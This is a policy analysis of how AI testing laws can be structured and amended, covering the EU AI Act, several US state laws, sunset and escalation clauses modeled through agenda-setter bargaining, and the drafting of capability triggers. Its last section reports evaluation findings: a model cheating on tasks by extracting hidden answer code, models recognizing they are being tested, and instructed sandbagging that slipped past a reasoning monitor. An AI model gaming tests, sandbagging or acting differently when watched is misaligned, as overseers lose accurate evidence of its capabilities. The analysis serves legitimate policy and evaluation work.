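Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act also works on one model at a time, but its conditions are much stricter. The US Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and make a new finding at least every 90 days. Article 93 requires only that a request be "necessary and appropriate", and sets no end date for restrictions. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask for risk reduction but not before it asks for withdrawal, the harsher measure. A court might well demand strong evidence anyway. Still, someone worried about informal licensing could reasonably object to such a broad power,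 because a company that knows the Commission can withdraw its model has a reason to follow informal advice.

People who want licensing complain instead that recall comes late. If Northlight had published Heron's weights, a recall could not have retrieved copies already downloaded. The Commission's authority before release is also less certain. Its guidance describes the rules as applying to providers that place models on the EU market, so a company might argue that the AI Office cannot demand access to an unreleased model. These questions were still new in December 2026 because Article 92 had applied only since 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

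### A threshold that the Commission can move

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a rule that changes less essential parts of a law without new legislation. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons for a change. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the thresholds, and cheaper computing is a reason to raise them.

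The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, whereas the official in the FRONTIER Act could only raise it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the Commission can adjust the threshold or add others to keep singling out the most advanced models. If the Commission holds to that aim, the threshold will probably rise as computing power grows.

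Suppose the Commission instead wants to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, on 1 February 2027. Either body can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the new threshold can take effect in May, or in August after an extension. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament, including absent members, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

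In S. 2938, the US bill with a similar clause, an official's proposal to change coverage has no effect until Congress approves it. The Commission can change the European threshold even if legislators do nothing, but it also decides when a change is "necessary", and the article sets no deadline for it to review the threshold.

The Commission can use a delegated act under Article 51(3) to change which models the rules cover, and it could place many more developers under the duties for systemic risk by lowering the threshold. It can't use a delegated act to require permission for release. To introduce such licensing, it would have to propose an amendment to the Act, which Parliament and the Council would have to pass.

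### Powers that renew themselves

The Commission holds the power to change thresholds for five years at a time. Article 97, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), starts the first period on 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the end of October 2028. The power renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects by about the end of April 2029.

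The five-year limit resembles a sunset clause, but the power continues unless Parliament or the Council objects. The next European elections are due in June 2029, so the outgoing Parliament would have to object in its last weeks. The first general review of the Act isn't due until August 2029, three months after the deadline for objecting.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, without waiting for 2029. Either way, delegated acts already in force remain valid. If Parliament ended the power while the threshold was still 10^25, it would stay there until legislators amended the Act. Because a fixed threshold gradually covers more models, members of Parliament who voted to end the power in order to lighten regulation might increase it instead.

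### The reviews and the 2026 Omnibus

Most of the large reviews are not yet due. The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists them, and the first to cover general-purpose models are due by 2 August 2028. By then the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether to strengthen it. It must also report on supervision under the Act generally, and on standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy, including whether binding measures are needed. The Commission must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and must assess enforcement by 2 August 2031.

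The Commission has to attach a proposal for amendment to the general report only "where appropriate". Parliament and the Council receive the reports, but Article 112 doesn't require them to vote on anything. One difference from the American bills is that the Commission, which writes the review, normally has the sole right to propose EU legislation. It can therefore start the change it recommends or prevent one by proposing nothing.

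The Commission must already assess each year whether to change the list of high-risk uses of AI and the list of banned practices, and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. Two of these assessments had fallen due by August 2026, counting from 1 August 2024. Neither list deals with frontier models as such, so legislators would not learn from the yearly review whether Article 93 works.

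Parliament and the Council added to the banned practices in 2026. From 2 December, the Act prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such uses. In the recital explaining the ban, the legislators mention the duty to keep the list under review, but they justify the ban by the spread of such systems and cite no finding from a yearly assessment. The review may have kept the subject on the agenda, but it is hard to show that it did more.

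These bans were part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51, 92, 93 or 112. It added two delegated powers to Article 97, with their own five-year period that began on 27 July 2026. One lets the Commission limit certain high-risk requirements where product law already gives equal protection, and the other lets it update a list used to designate certifying bodies.

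The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice for general-purpose models through a binding act. The Commission must still assess whether the codes cover providers' legal duties and publish its assessment. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office clearer powers over many systems that a company builds on its own model. If Northlight ran a chatbot based on its model Heron, the office could inspect Northlight's premises and impose daily penalties for disobeying certain orders.

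The Omnibus's largest change was to delay the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for systems such as AI used in hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties had been due to begin.

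The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) originally proposed a trigger under which these duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the December 2027 and August 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept only the dates. This gave companies certainty, but they may face the same problem again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

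This history is some evidence against the worry that a law becomes hard to change once it is in force. The EU amended a major AI law within two years, before any of its large reviews, and less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. But most of the amendments reduced or postponed duties that companies found costly, so they are weak evidence of how easily the EU could add a licensing requirement that companies opposed.

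### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws apply to models above 10^26 operations. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Officials don't routinely test models and have no power to approve or refuse their release. Comparisons by CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy think tank, mention no expiry date in any of the laws.

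California's SB 53 has the clearest review clause. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature doesn't have to consider the recommendations, and the definitions change only if it passes a bill and the governor signs it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June 2026 federal draft contained a similar duty, with yearly recommendations from 2028.

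New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives state officials more discretion. They can write rules to implement the law, so they can correct a vague term or adjust other details without returning to the legislature, but they can't use this power to create licensing. Developers must register from November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. It would require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. The legislature had passed the bill by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum described it as awaiting the governor's signature. The late start would give developers and auditors time to prepare, and if the bill becomes law, the duty would begin without another vote. SB 315 and the RAISE Act also allow a higher fine, up to $3 million, for repeat violations. This form of escalation depends on a company's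 conduct rather than on what its models can do.

Audit requirements had already failed in California and New York. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan also omit the shutdown requirement from California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

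Illinois adopted its audit rule through an ordinary vote, not through a trigger or review clause in the earlier New York and California laws. If other states can copy a stricter rule, the lack of an escalation trigger matters less, though federal preemption could prevent them from doing so. Opponents of stricter rules can point out that legislators in New York and California considered compulsory audits and rejected them, a decision that an automatic trigger would have overridden.

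Private verification appears in two other state measures. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. The expiry date would have applied to each designation rather than to the law, so the state could have dropped a careless certifier without repealing the law. The bill did not pass that year. Virginia's legislators considered a licensing system for verifiers, but the law they enacted in 2026, SB 384, only requires a legislative commission to study the idea.

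### What each clause can change

Some of these clauses change legal duties or powers without a new decision, some let an agency change them, and the rest lead only to a report or recommendation. The table groups the main clauses in that order.

| Effect | Clause | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes duties or powers itself | EU presumption above 10^25 operations | Nobody | A model over the line gets the systemic-risk duties |
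| Changes duties or powers itself | EU delegated powers, renewed every five years | Parliament or the Council, to stop renewal | The Commission keeps the powers |
| Changes duties or powers itself | Later start dates, such as 2028 for Illinois audits | Nobody, once the law is in force | The duties begin |
| Lets an agency make the change | EU threshold under Article 51(3) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The threshold stays at 10^25 |
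| Lets an agency make the change | EU designation of a smaller model | The Commission | The model stays outside the systemic-risk class |
| Lets an agency make the change | Rulemaking under New York's RAISE Act | State officials | The statute applies without further detail |
| Produces only a report | EU reviews under Article 112 | The Commission, then Parliament and the Council | The Act stays the same |
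| Produces only a report | Yearly review of definitions in California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology, then the legislature | The definitions stay the same |
| Produces only a report | Virginia's study of private verifiers | A legislative commission, then the legislature | Virginia has no licensing system for verifiers |

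## Why the default outcome decides who gains

The default outcome matters even when the legislature acts, because each side compares any offer with what it will get if there is no deal. A side that dreads the default may have to accept a poor offer that a side content with it could refuse. Two testing laws that start with identical duties can therefore be quite different three years later if only one is set to expire.

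### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out this logic for local spending. In the model, only an agenda setter can make a proposal, such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law fixed in advance. The worse that level is for voters, the larger the budget the superintendent can get them to accept.

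One of Romer and Rosenthal's examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The best size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on the condition of the old one, but voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in bad shape. Oregon's school districts could be used to test the model. Each district could spend up to a limit without a vote. The limit started from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6 percent a year. Many districts had a low base, and for some the fallback was zero. The model predicts that, other things equal, these districts would spend more than districts with a generous fallback. Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing the statistical test when they published.

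Romer and Rosenthal also applied the model, more speculatively, to a 1976 Senate sunset bill, which would have required Congress to reauthorize federal programs at least every five years in the hope of eliminating outdated ones. They suggested that the bill might have the opposite effect for programs most members wanted to keep. An agency that controlled the proposal could ask for a larger budget, since the alternative would be no program at all.

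### Three defaults on one scale

The same reasoning applies to AI laws if we put them on a scale of strictness, where 0 is no law, 4 is an access-only law and 10 is licensing. A 2 might be a duty to register models, and a 7 might be a requirement that only the riskiest models get approval. One actor proposes a law, another can block it, and each prefers the option closest to its own ideal point.

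Suppose the country where Northlight develops its model Heron has an access-only law. The chair of the committee that writes AI bills has an ideal of 7, and the president, who can veto them, has an ideal of 3. The president will accept any law at least as close to 3 as the default is, and the chair picks the law in that range closest to 7.

- **Permanent law (default 4).** The default is 1 point from the president's ideal, so the president accepts anything from 2 to 4. The best the chair can do is 4, and the law stays as it is.
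- **Sunset (default 0).** The default is 3 points away, so the president accepts anything from 0 to 6. The chair proposes 6.
- **Automatic escalation (default 10).** The default is 7 points away, so the president accepts anything on the scale. The chair proposes 7 and gets it.

The president is indifferent between a law set at 6 and no law. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, but a cautious chair would offer 5.9, which the president would prefer to no law.

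If the blocker's ideal is *b* and the default is *d*, the blocker accepts anything between *b* − |*b* − *d*| and *b* + |*b* − *d*|. The table applies this rule to two more pairs of actors.

| Proposer's ideal | Blocker's ideal | Permanent law (default 4) | Sunset (default 0) | Automatic escalation (default 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

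A president who wants 1 is only 1 point from having no law, so when the law is about to expire, the president accepts nothing above 2. The chair, who wants 7, has to settle for 2 to avoid getting nothing. If instead the chair wants 1 and the president wants 7, the president will sign anything to avoid a lapse, so the chair gets 1. Under automatic escalation, the same president is 3 points from the default and accepts nothing below 4, so the law stays at access-only.

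In the strict model, a sunset helps the proposer if the blocker prefers the current law to no law, and otherwise it helps the blocker. Roughly, the side that can better tolerate a lapse gains. For example, an actor with an ideal of 1 gains from the sunset against an opponent at 7, whether it proposes or blocks. The exception is the pair with a chair at 7 and a president at 3. A lapse would leave the chair 7 points from the ideal and the president only 3, yet the sunset moves the law toward the chair, because the president would rather keep the existing law than lose it and can't make a counteroffer in this model.

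The rough lesson holds better when both sides can make offers. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for bargaining between equals, picks the law that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains over the default. With ideals of 7 and 3 and a default of 0, that law is 3, where each side gains 3 points and the product is 9. At 4, the gains are 4 and 2 and the product is 8. So the president, who minds a lapse less, gets the law he wants. Real legislatures probably fall between this case and one where only one side can make offers, so controlling the committee chair's office is very valuable in the year a law expires.

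An escalation trigger is also a weaker threat than the last column suggests, because its condition may never be met. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that an official will make the finding that starts licensing. For the president with an ideal of 3, the outcome then has a three-in-four chance of being 1 point from his ideal and a one-in-four chance of being 7 points from it, or 2.5 points on average. He will accept anything up to 5.5, so the chair gains something from the trigger but can't get 7.

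### Where the model is too simple

Romer and Rosenthal modeled a single vote, with no vote trading and no uncertainty about what voters want. Their later paper *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) considers uncertain turnout and a series of elections. Four complications seem to matter most for testing laws.

A legislature can repeal what an earlier one enacted. American courts treat it as a basic constitutional principle that Congress can't make a statute immune from repeal by a later Congress. A few scholars dispute the principle, but a drafter has to assume that it holds. A clause that starts licensing in 2030 therefore takes effect only if every Congress until then leaves it in place.

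A legislature that has the right to repeal a law may not have the votes to do it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), a law review study of expiring statutes, describes a debate about this in the first Congress. Some members thought a new revenue law needed no expiry date, since a future Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison also wanted an expiry date, and their side won.

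The scale illustrates Gerry's point. Anyone with a veto can block a repeal, so a default of 10 is a strong threat as long as one of them prefers it to the replacement. An election can change that. If the next chair has an ideal of 2 and the next president an ideal of 3, they will agree on 2 and licensing will never start. Congress has repealed at least one automatic trigger before it took effect. A supporter of licensing therefore has a reason to want the escalation to come soon after the law passes, while an opponent has a reason to want several elections in between.

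Several actors may also be able to block the same bill. A federal bill usually needs the support of the House, 60 senators and the president. Suppose a law is about to expire, and a chair whose ideal is 7 faces two blockers whose ideals are 3 and 1. The first accepts anything up to 6, but the second accepts nothing above 2. The result is 2, because the blocker who minds a lapse least sets the limit.

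More blockers can also make a sunset useful to both camps. With a permanent law at 4 and blockers at 3 and 7, no change is possible, because the first refuses anything stricter and the second anything weaker. If the law is about to expire, both will accept any law from 0 to 6, so the chair has room to negotiate. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal of temporary laws and concludes that it depends on the underlying permanent policy and whether key legislative actors can accept it, not on the temporary policy itself.

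If a federal testing law lapsed, state laws, export controls and voluntary agreements with developers would remain, so the underlying policy wouldn't be a true zero on the scale. An ally of the industry who expects strict state rules to fill the gap might fear a lapse much more than the scale suggests. If he expects the states to do nothing, he can happily let the law expire.

The model also assumes that the chair always makes an offer and that the offer gets a vote. Legislatures often do nothing because they are busy. An expiry date helps a law get attention. Gersen cites a 1992 count in which expiring laws significantly limited the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. But a crowded calendar can also cause a lapse that nobody wanted.

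We can estimate how much of this risk a supporter of stricter rules should tolerate. For the chair with an ideal of 7, the permanent law is 3 points away. The sunset leads to a law 1 point away if the vote takes place, and to no law, 7 points away, if it doesn't. If the chance of an accidental lapse is one in three, the two options are equally good, because the sunset's average distance is also 3 (two-thirds of 1 plus one-third of 7). If the chance is higher, the chair is better off with the permanent law, even though the sunset gives her a strong position in any negotiation that takes place. We have treated each point of distance as equally bad, which is surely too simple for a law about catastrophic risks.

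Voters can also make a lapse worse for the president. The president with an ideal of 1 was comfortable without a law. But if hackers use an untested model to shut down hospitals a month after the law expires, voters may blame him for vetoing the renewal. If he fears that blame as much as another 3 points of distance, a lapse is as bad for him as a law 4 points from his ideal, and he will accept anything up to 5 instead of 2. The chair can't count on this, because voters might instead blame her for insisting on too strict a bill. If licensing takes effect automatically and delays a popular product, voters may blame whoever blocked a milder law.

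All of this depends on people believing that the default will take effect. If everybody expects a routine renewal, an expiry date puts no pressure on anyone. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the think tank Archbridge Institute, finds that American state sunset laws are most effective when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators don't renew out of habit.

### Whether legislators learn from temporary laws

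So far each side's ideal has been fixed. But after three years of test results, the president might decide that 3 is too weak, or the chair that 7 is too strict. Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that a legislature that knows little about a problem is likely to get its first decision wrong, and an expiry date forces it to decide again when there is more evidence.

Gersen would make temporary laws the normal choice for newly recognized risks. After a frightening event, people often overestimate the danger and demand action at once. A temporary law lets politicians respond and gives the alarm time to fade before they commit permanently. Gersen adds that people may also underestimate a danger before it materializes, so waiting isn't always wise. Lawmakers could make either mistake with AI, by passing a law that is too strict a month after a hospital attack or one that is too weak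 in a quiet year.

His third argument is that having to seek renewal encourages companies to be honest. Companies usually know more about their products than legislators do, and can profit from hiding what they know. If they have to come back for a renewal, legislators can punish them for having given misleading testimony the first time.

Gersen tested these ideas on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which made the federal government share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. The expiry date was supposed to encourage candor, but apparently it didn't. Industry witnesses told Congress that private companies could readily insure natural disasters but not terrorism, even though insurers had lobbied for similar federal support against natural disasters in several earlier Congresses. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment for one portion of the theory", but he still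 thinks a temporary law suited such an uncertain situation.

Better information doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Gersen mentions a tax credit for hiring certain workers that Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. He concludes that renewal is neither automatic nor always thoughtful. A study of Israel's parliament, summarized by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), found that most of its temporary laws had expired. That counts against the common belief that temporary laws never end, though some of those laws may have dealt with problems that went away by themselves.

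In *Lasting Legislation*, the main reply to Gersen, Kysar (2011) doubts that legislators learn much. She argues that interest groups often prevent them from using the information, and that legislators can't tell in advance how long a temporary law should last or which parts of it should expire. Congress also makes its own procedural rules and can get around them when it likes. Legislators can study a permanent law too, but Gersen's best answer is probably that a permanent law gives them no deadline for acting on what they find.

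Gersen also raises the problem that people may behave differently under a law they expect to end. Northlight might not build a secure room for government testers if it expects to need it for only three years. The legislature would then judge the testing system by a worse version than a permanent law would have produced. Gersen expects temporary laws to be more informative when the evidence comes from outside, such as scientific research, than when it comes from how companies respond to the law. By that reasoning, legislators would learn a fair amount from a temporary testing law about what models can do, but less about what permanent rules would cost.

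A legislature can also design a law as an experiment. Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* proposes a legal framework for laws that try out new rules for a set time and on a small scale. Ranchordás (2021) draws on the methods of field experiments to make such trials more transparent and objective. For example, a testing law could randomly assign new models to 30 or 60 days of government testing, and officials could then compare how many serious flaws the testers find in each group.

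That would tell legislators more than an ordinary sunset, which gives them nothing to compare the law with. But a three-year trial may include only a couple of dozen frontier models, too few for a reliable comparison unless the difference is large. Northlight would also complain if a lottery made it wait a month longer than its rival. The principles Ranchordás discusses include equal treatment and legal certainty.

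Reviewers have judged her evidence differently. Leiden University's *Book Review of Sofia Ranchordas' scholarship* (2016) quotes Yaniv Roznai, who called the book superb and said it makes readers reconsider the usual view of permanent legislation. A German review, *Evidenzbasierte Gesetzgebung*, credits the book with starting a legal debate but finds empirical weaknesses. The case for experimental laws is therefore mostly about good design, and doesn't yet show that legislatures that use them end up with better laws.

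Another possible benefit doesn't depend on legislators. In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013) propose temporary law as a kind of nudge. If developers got used to outside testing and found it useful, some might continue it after the law lapsed. Opponents of licensing might like that this leaves the choice to companies, but they might also see it as the informal pressure they fear.

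### Whether expiry dates invite payment for renewal

Kysar's other main objection is that when a law keeps expiring, companies that benefit from it have to lobby for every renewal, and legislators can collect campaign contributions and other support each time. Economists call such gains rents. She adds that repeated expiry makes it hard for companies and governments to plan.

Most of the evidence comes from taxes. Kysar reports that lists from the early 1990s show fewer than two dozen expiring tax provisions, while a list for 2009 to 2020 has 251. Orszag and Gale (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, found that tax sunsets had usually involved minor provisions until the 2001 tax cut set a huge sunset for the end of 2010. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that the resulting uncertainty gave legislators opportunities to extract rents from lobbyists.

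Congress used expiry dates much more often, but these counts don't show that anybody paid more because of them. Much of the increase has another cause. Congressional budget rules make a temporary tax cut look cheaper than a permanent one, which gives its supporters a reason to add an end date. This motive would be weak for a testing law, which costs the government little.

Gersen had already questioned the argument about payments, because a company should pay less for a shorter benefit. Suppose a law is worth $10 million a year to Northlight, and the company values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the year before. A permanent law is worth $100 million to it today. A three-year law is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1, or $27.1 million. If Northlight paid that much at the start and again at every renewal, the payments would also total $100 million in today's money. More frequent deals don't necessarily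 bring in more money, although Gersen accepts that cheaper laws might attract smaller interest groups that couldn't afford a permanent one.

The calculation assumes that each renewal is worth the same to Northlight as the original law. After three years the company may have arranged its whole business around the law, and would then pay more to keep it. So Kysar's worry seems most serious for provisions that companies want. The June 2026 House draft, for example, would have ended federal preemption of state AI laws after three years, and developers would have had a strong reason to pay for its renewal. They have less reason to pay to renew a duty to give testers access, and those who dislike the duty might spend money to let it lapse.

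Gersen and Kysar disagree less about AI testing than their general positions suggest. Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is weaker for emergency and experimental measures, and Gersen's preference for them is strongest where a risk is new and poorly understood. A testing law for frontier models fits both descriptions fairly well. In the later *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) prefers to address legislative inertia with laws that update themselves when a stated condition is met, rather than with temporary laws. An escalation trigger works this way, but officials must be able to recognize when its condition is met, and such a condition is hard to write for AI capabilities.

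## How a capability trigger is written, and where it can fail

People who have the same test results often disagree about whether an AI model has met a trigger's condition. A complete capability trigger specifies a measure, who applies it, who makes the finding, the consequence, and how the consequence can be ended. In the earlier power-grid clause, the Director makes the finding, and the consequence is licensing for every covered model after 90 days. The clause names an ability, disabling a regional grid without human help, but doesn't specify a test for it or who does the testing. It also provides no way to end the licensing requirement, which would continue until the legislature repealed it.

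### What the trigger measures

The simplest condition is a compute threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training operations equal six times the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If Northlight trains Heron with 10^12 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens, it uses about 3 × 10^26 operations. An official can check this figure against the data center's records.

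But the count of training operations becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations to reach the same capability. A model as capable as Heron would then need 10^26 operations after one year and about 3.3 × 10^25 after two, well below a 10^26 threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or let a model reason for longer in use, and the training count may miss most of that computing. So compute is a reasonable way to decide which models the government should test, but a poor condition for licensing.

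A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, comes closer to measuring ability, but benchmarks become outdated quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen test material in training, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws. A law tied to the original test would have needed an amendment, or an official with the power to replace the test. That official could then hasten or delay licensing by choosing an easier or harder test.

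Dangerous-capability tests look for a specific harm, which is what legislators care about, but their scores also depend on testers' choices, such as how to count refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score of 80 percent as a warning line. Astra got 63.33 percent right, but it also declined to answer many questions fully. When OpenAI counted those as correct to get an upper bound, the score was 90 percent. If a law's trigger is only "scores above 80 percent" and officials use the raw figure, a developer can stay under the line by training the model to refuse, even though anyone who got around the refusals could still use the ability.

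Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with human participants should give better evidence, but the company supported a long one and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

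An incident is easier to prove, since the harm or the break-in has already happened. But it comes too late for the first victims, and officials often depend on the company responsible to report it. A narrow definition can exclude an obvious case, as the AI Kill Switch Act's definition might have excluded the Hugging Face breach. An incident may also result from bad security rather than a new capability, so one careless company could trigger licensing for all the others.

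A legislature could instead borrow the levels that developers set for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. These levels already have some legal relevance, since in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document that applies parts of the framework to its duties under California and EU rules (OpenAI 2026). The developer is usually the first to know what its model can do. But if declaring the top level triggered a licensing requirement, every company would have a strong reason not to declare it, and the most candid company would face the requirement first.

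### A 24-hour line and GPT-5.6 Sol

Suppose a law requires licensing once a model's "50 percent time horizon" exceeds 24 hours. This measure, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

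METR calculated the result in three ways. The last two columns of the table apply two possible legal standards to the 24-hour line.

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% interval | Best estimate over 24 hours? | Whole interval over 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
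| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Unknown |

If the law uses the best estimate of the horizon, licensing depends on a scoring rule that the drafter may never have thought about. If the law requires testers to be confident that the horizon is above 24 hours, neither of the two methods with a published interval triggers licensing. If it is enough that testers can't rule out a horizon above 24 hours, every method triggers it.

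METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. But attackers don't have to follow the rules, so a law about cyberattacks might reasonably count cheating as success. Under METR's usual method, a model that cheats more would get a lower score and move further from the licensing threshold. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids having to choose between the two, but it removed all the data for several informative long tasks. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

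METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. In this case expert judgment was more useful than the figures. A law could use the figures only to trigger a review. If a model exceeded 24 hours under any of the three methods, an official would have to consider all the evidence and decide by a deadline whether the model is dangerous enough for licensing. The disadvantage is that an official with this much discretion can more easily reach the conclusion she wanted.

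### Test software and models that recognize tests

A score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds a model its tasks and stores its notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on a set of puzzle games without instructions was 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which is the same for every company. Its best score was 99.9 percent on a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations, and it scored 96.7 percent there even with the reasoning setting at "none". These games don't measure danger, but if a law set its trigger at 80 percent on a test that the harness affects this much, the choice of harness could determine whether a model met the trigger.

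ARC Prize publishes both figures, the one from the standard harness to compare companies fairly and the other to show what a model can do with tools designed for it. The higher figure seems more relevant to a law about dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will use the best tools available. OpenAI's own framework likewise treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

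A model's best score can rise after its release, when somebody writes a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. A drafter therefore has to decide whether a model already on sale can later set off the trigger. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also mislead legislators. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the lower figure came from the standard harness.

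Models increasingly show signs of recognizing that they are in a test. Apollo Research, a private testing group, found such signs in the written reasoning of 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 showed them in 27.7 percent at the high setting. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not strong evidence about how it behaves outside tests.

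The main danger for a capability trigger is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. OpenAI tested this by telling its models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions, so these tests show that it can hide an ability but not that it has done so on its own.

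A law could tell officials to treat a low score as inconclusive if the model often recognized the test. This would stop a developer from relying on a doubtful result. But if an inconclusive result counted as a finding that the model has the capability, nearly every new model might trigger licensing. It is probably better to require more testing by a deadline.

### Who measures, and who makes the finding

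The tester can be the developer, a private group or a government laboratory. A developer has the best access to the model but also the most to lose from a high score. Private testers depend on the developer's cooperation. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. Apollo's testing of Astra lasted only three days.

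A law can fix some of these problems by giving testers a minimum amount of time, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the model's full written reasoning. Otherwise, a developer can hand over a weaker version or answer questions slowly until the testers run out of time. A government laboratory can have these rights too, but an agency that would rather not find a dangerous capability can avoid finding one by running few tests.

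The power-grid clause begins with "if the Director finds", which leaves her free never to consider the question. A stronger clause would use the words "shall determine" and require her to decide within 60 days of each test whether the model has the capability, and to publish her reasons either way. She could still decide against the evidence, but she would have to explain the decision publicly. The law could also treat a missed deadline as a finding that the model has the capability, although developers would then bear the consequences of the agency's delay. People who oppose licensing also have reason to worry that a Director will make the finding too readily. They might want the law to require a second official's agreement and give developers a chance to answer the evidence before the finding takes effect.

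### What follows, and how it ends

A trigger's consequence can apply to the tested model, to its developer or to every covered model. An official will probably be more reluctant to make a finding that affects a whole industry, so a trigger that leads straight to general licensing may never go off. A drafter can use smaller steps instead, such as extra testing after one finding and licensing only after several developers reach the same level. Anthropic has set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that become stricter as risk grows.

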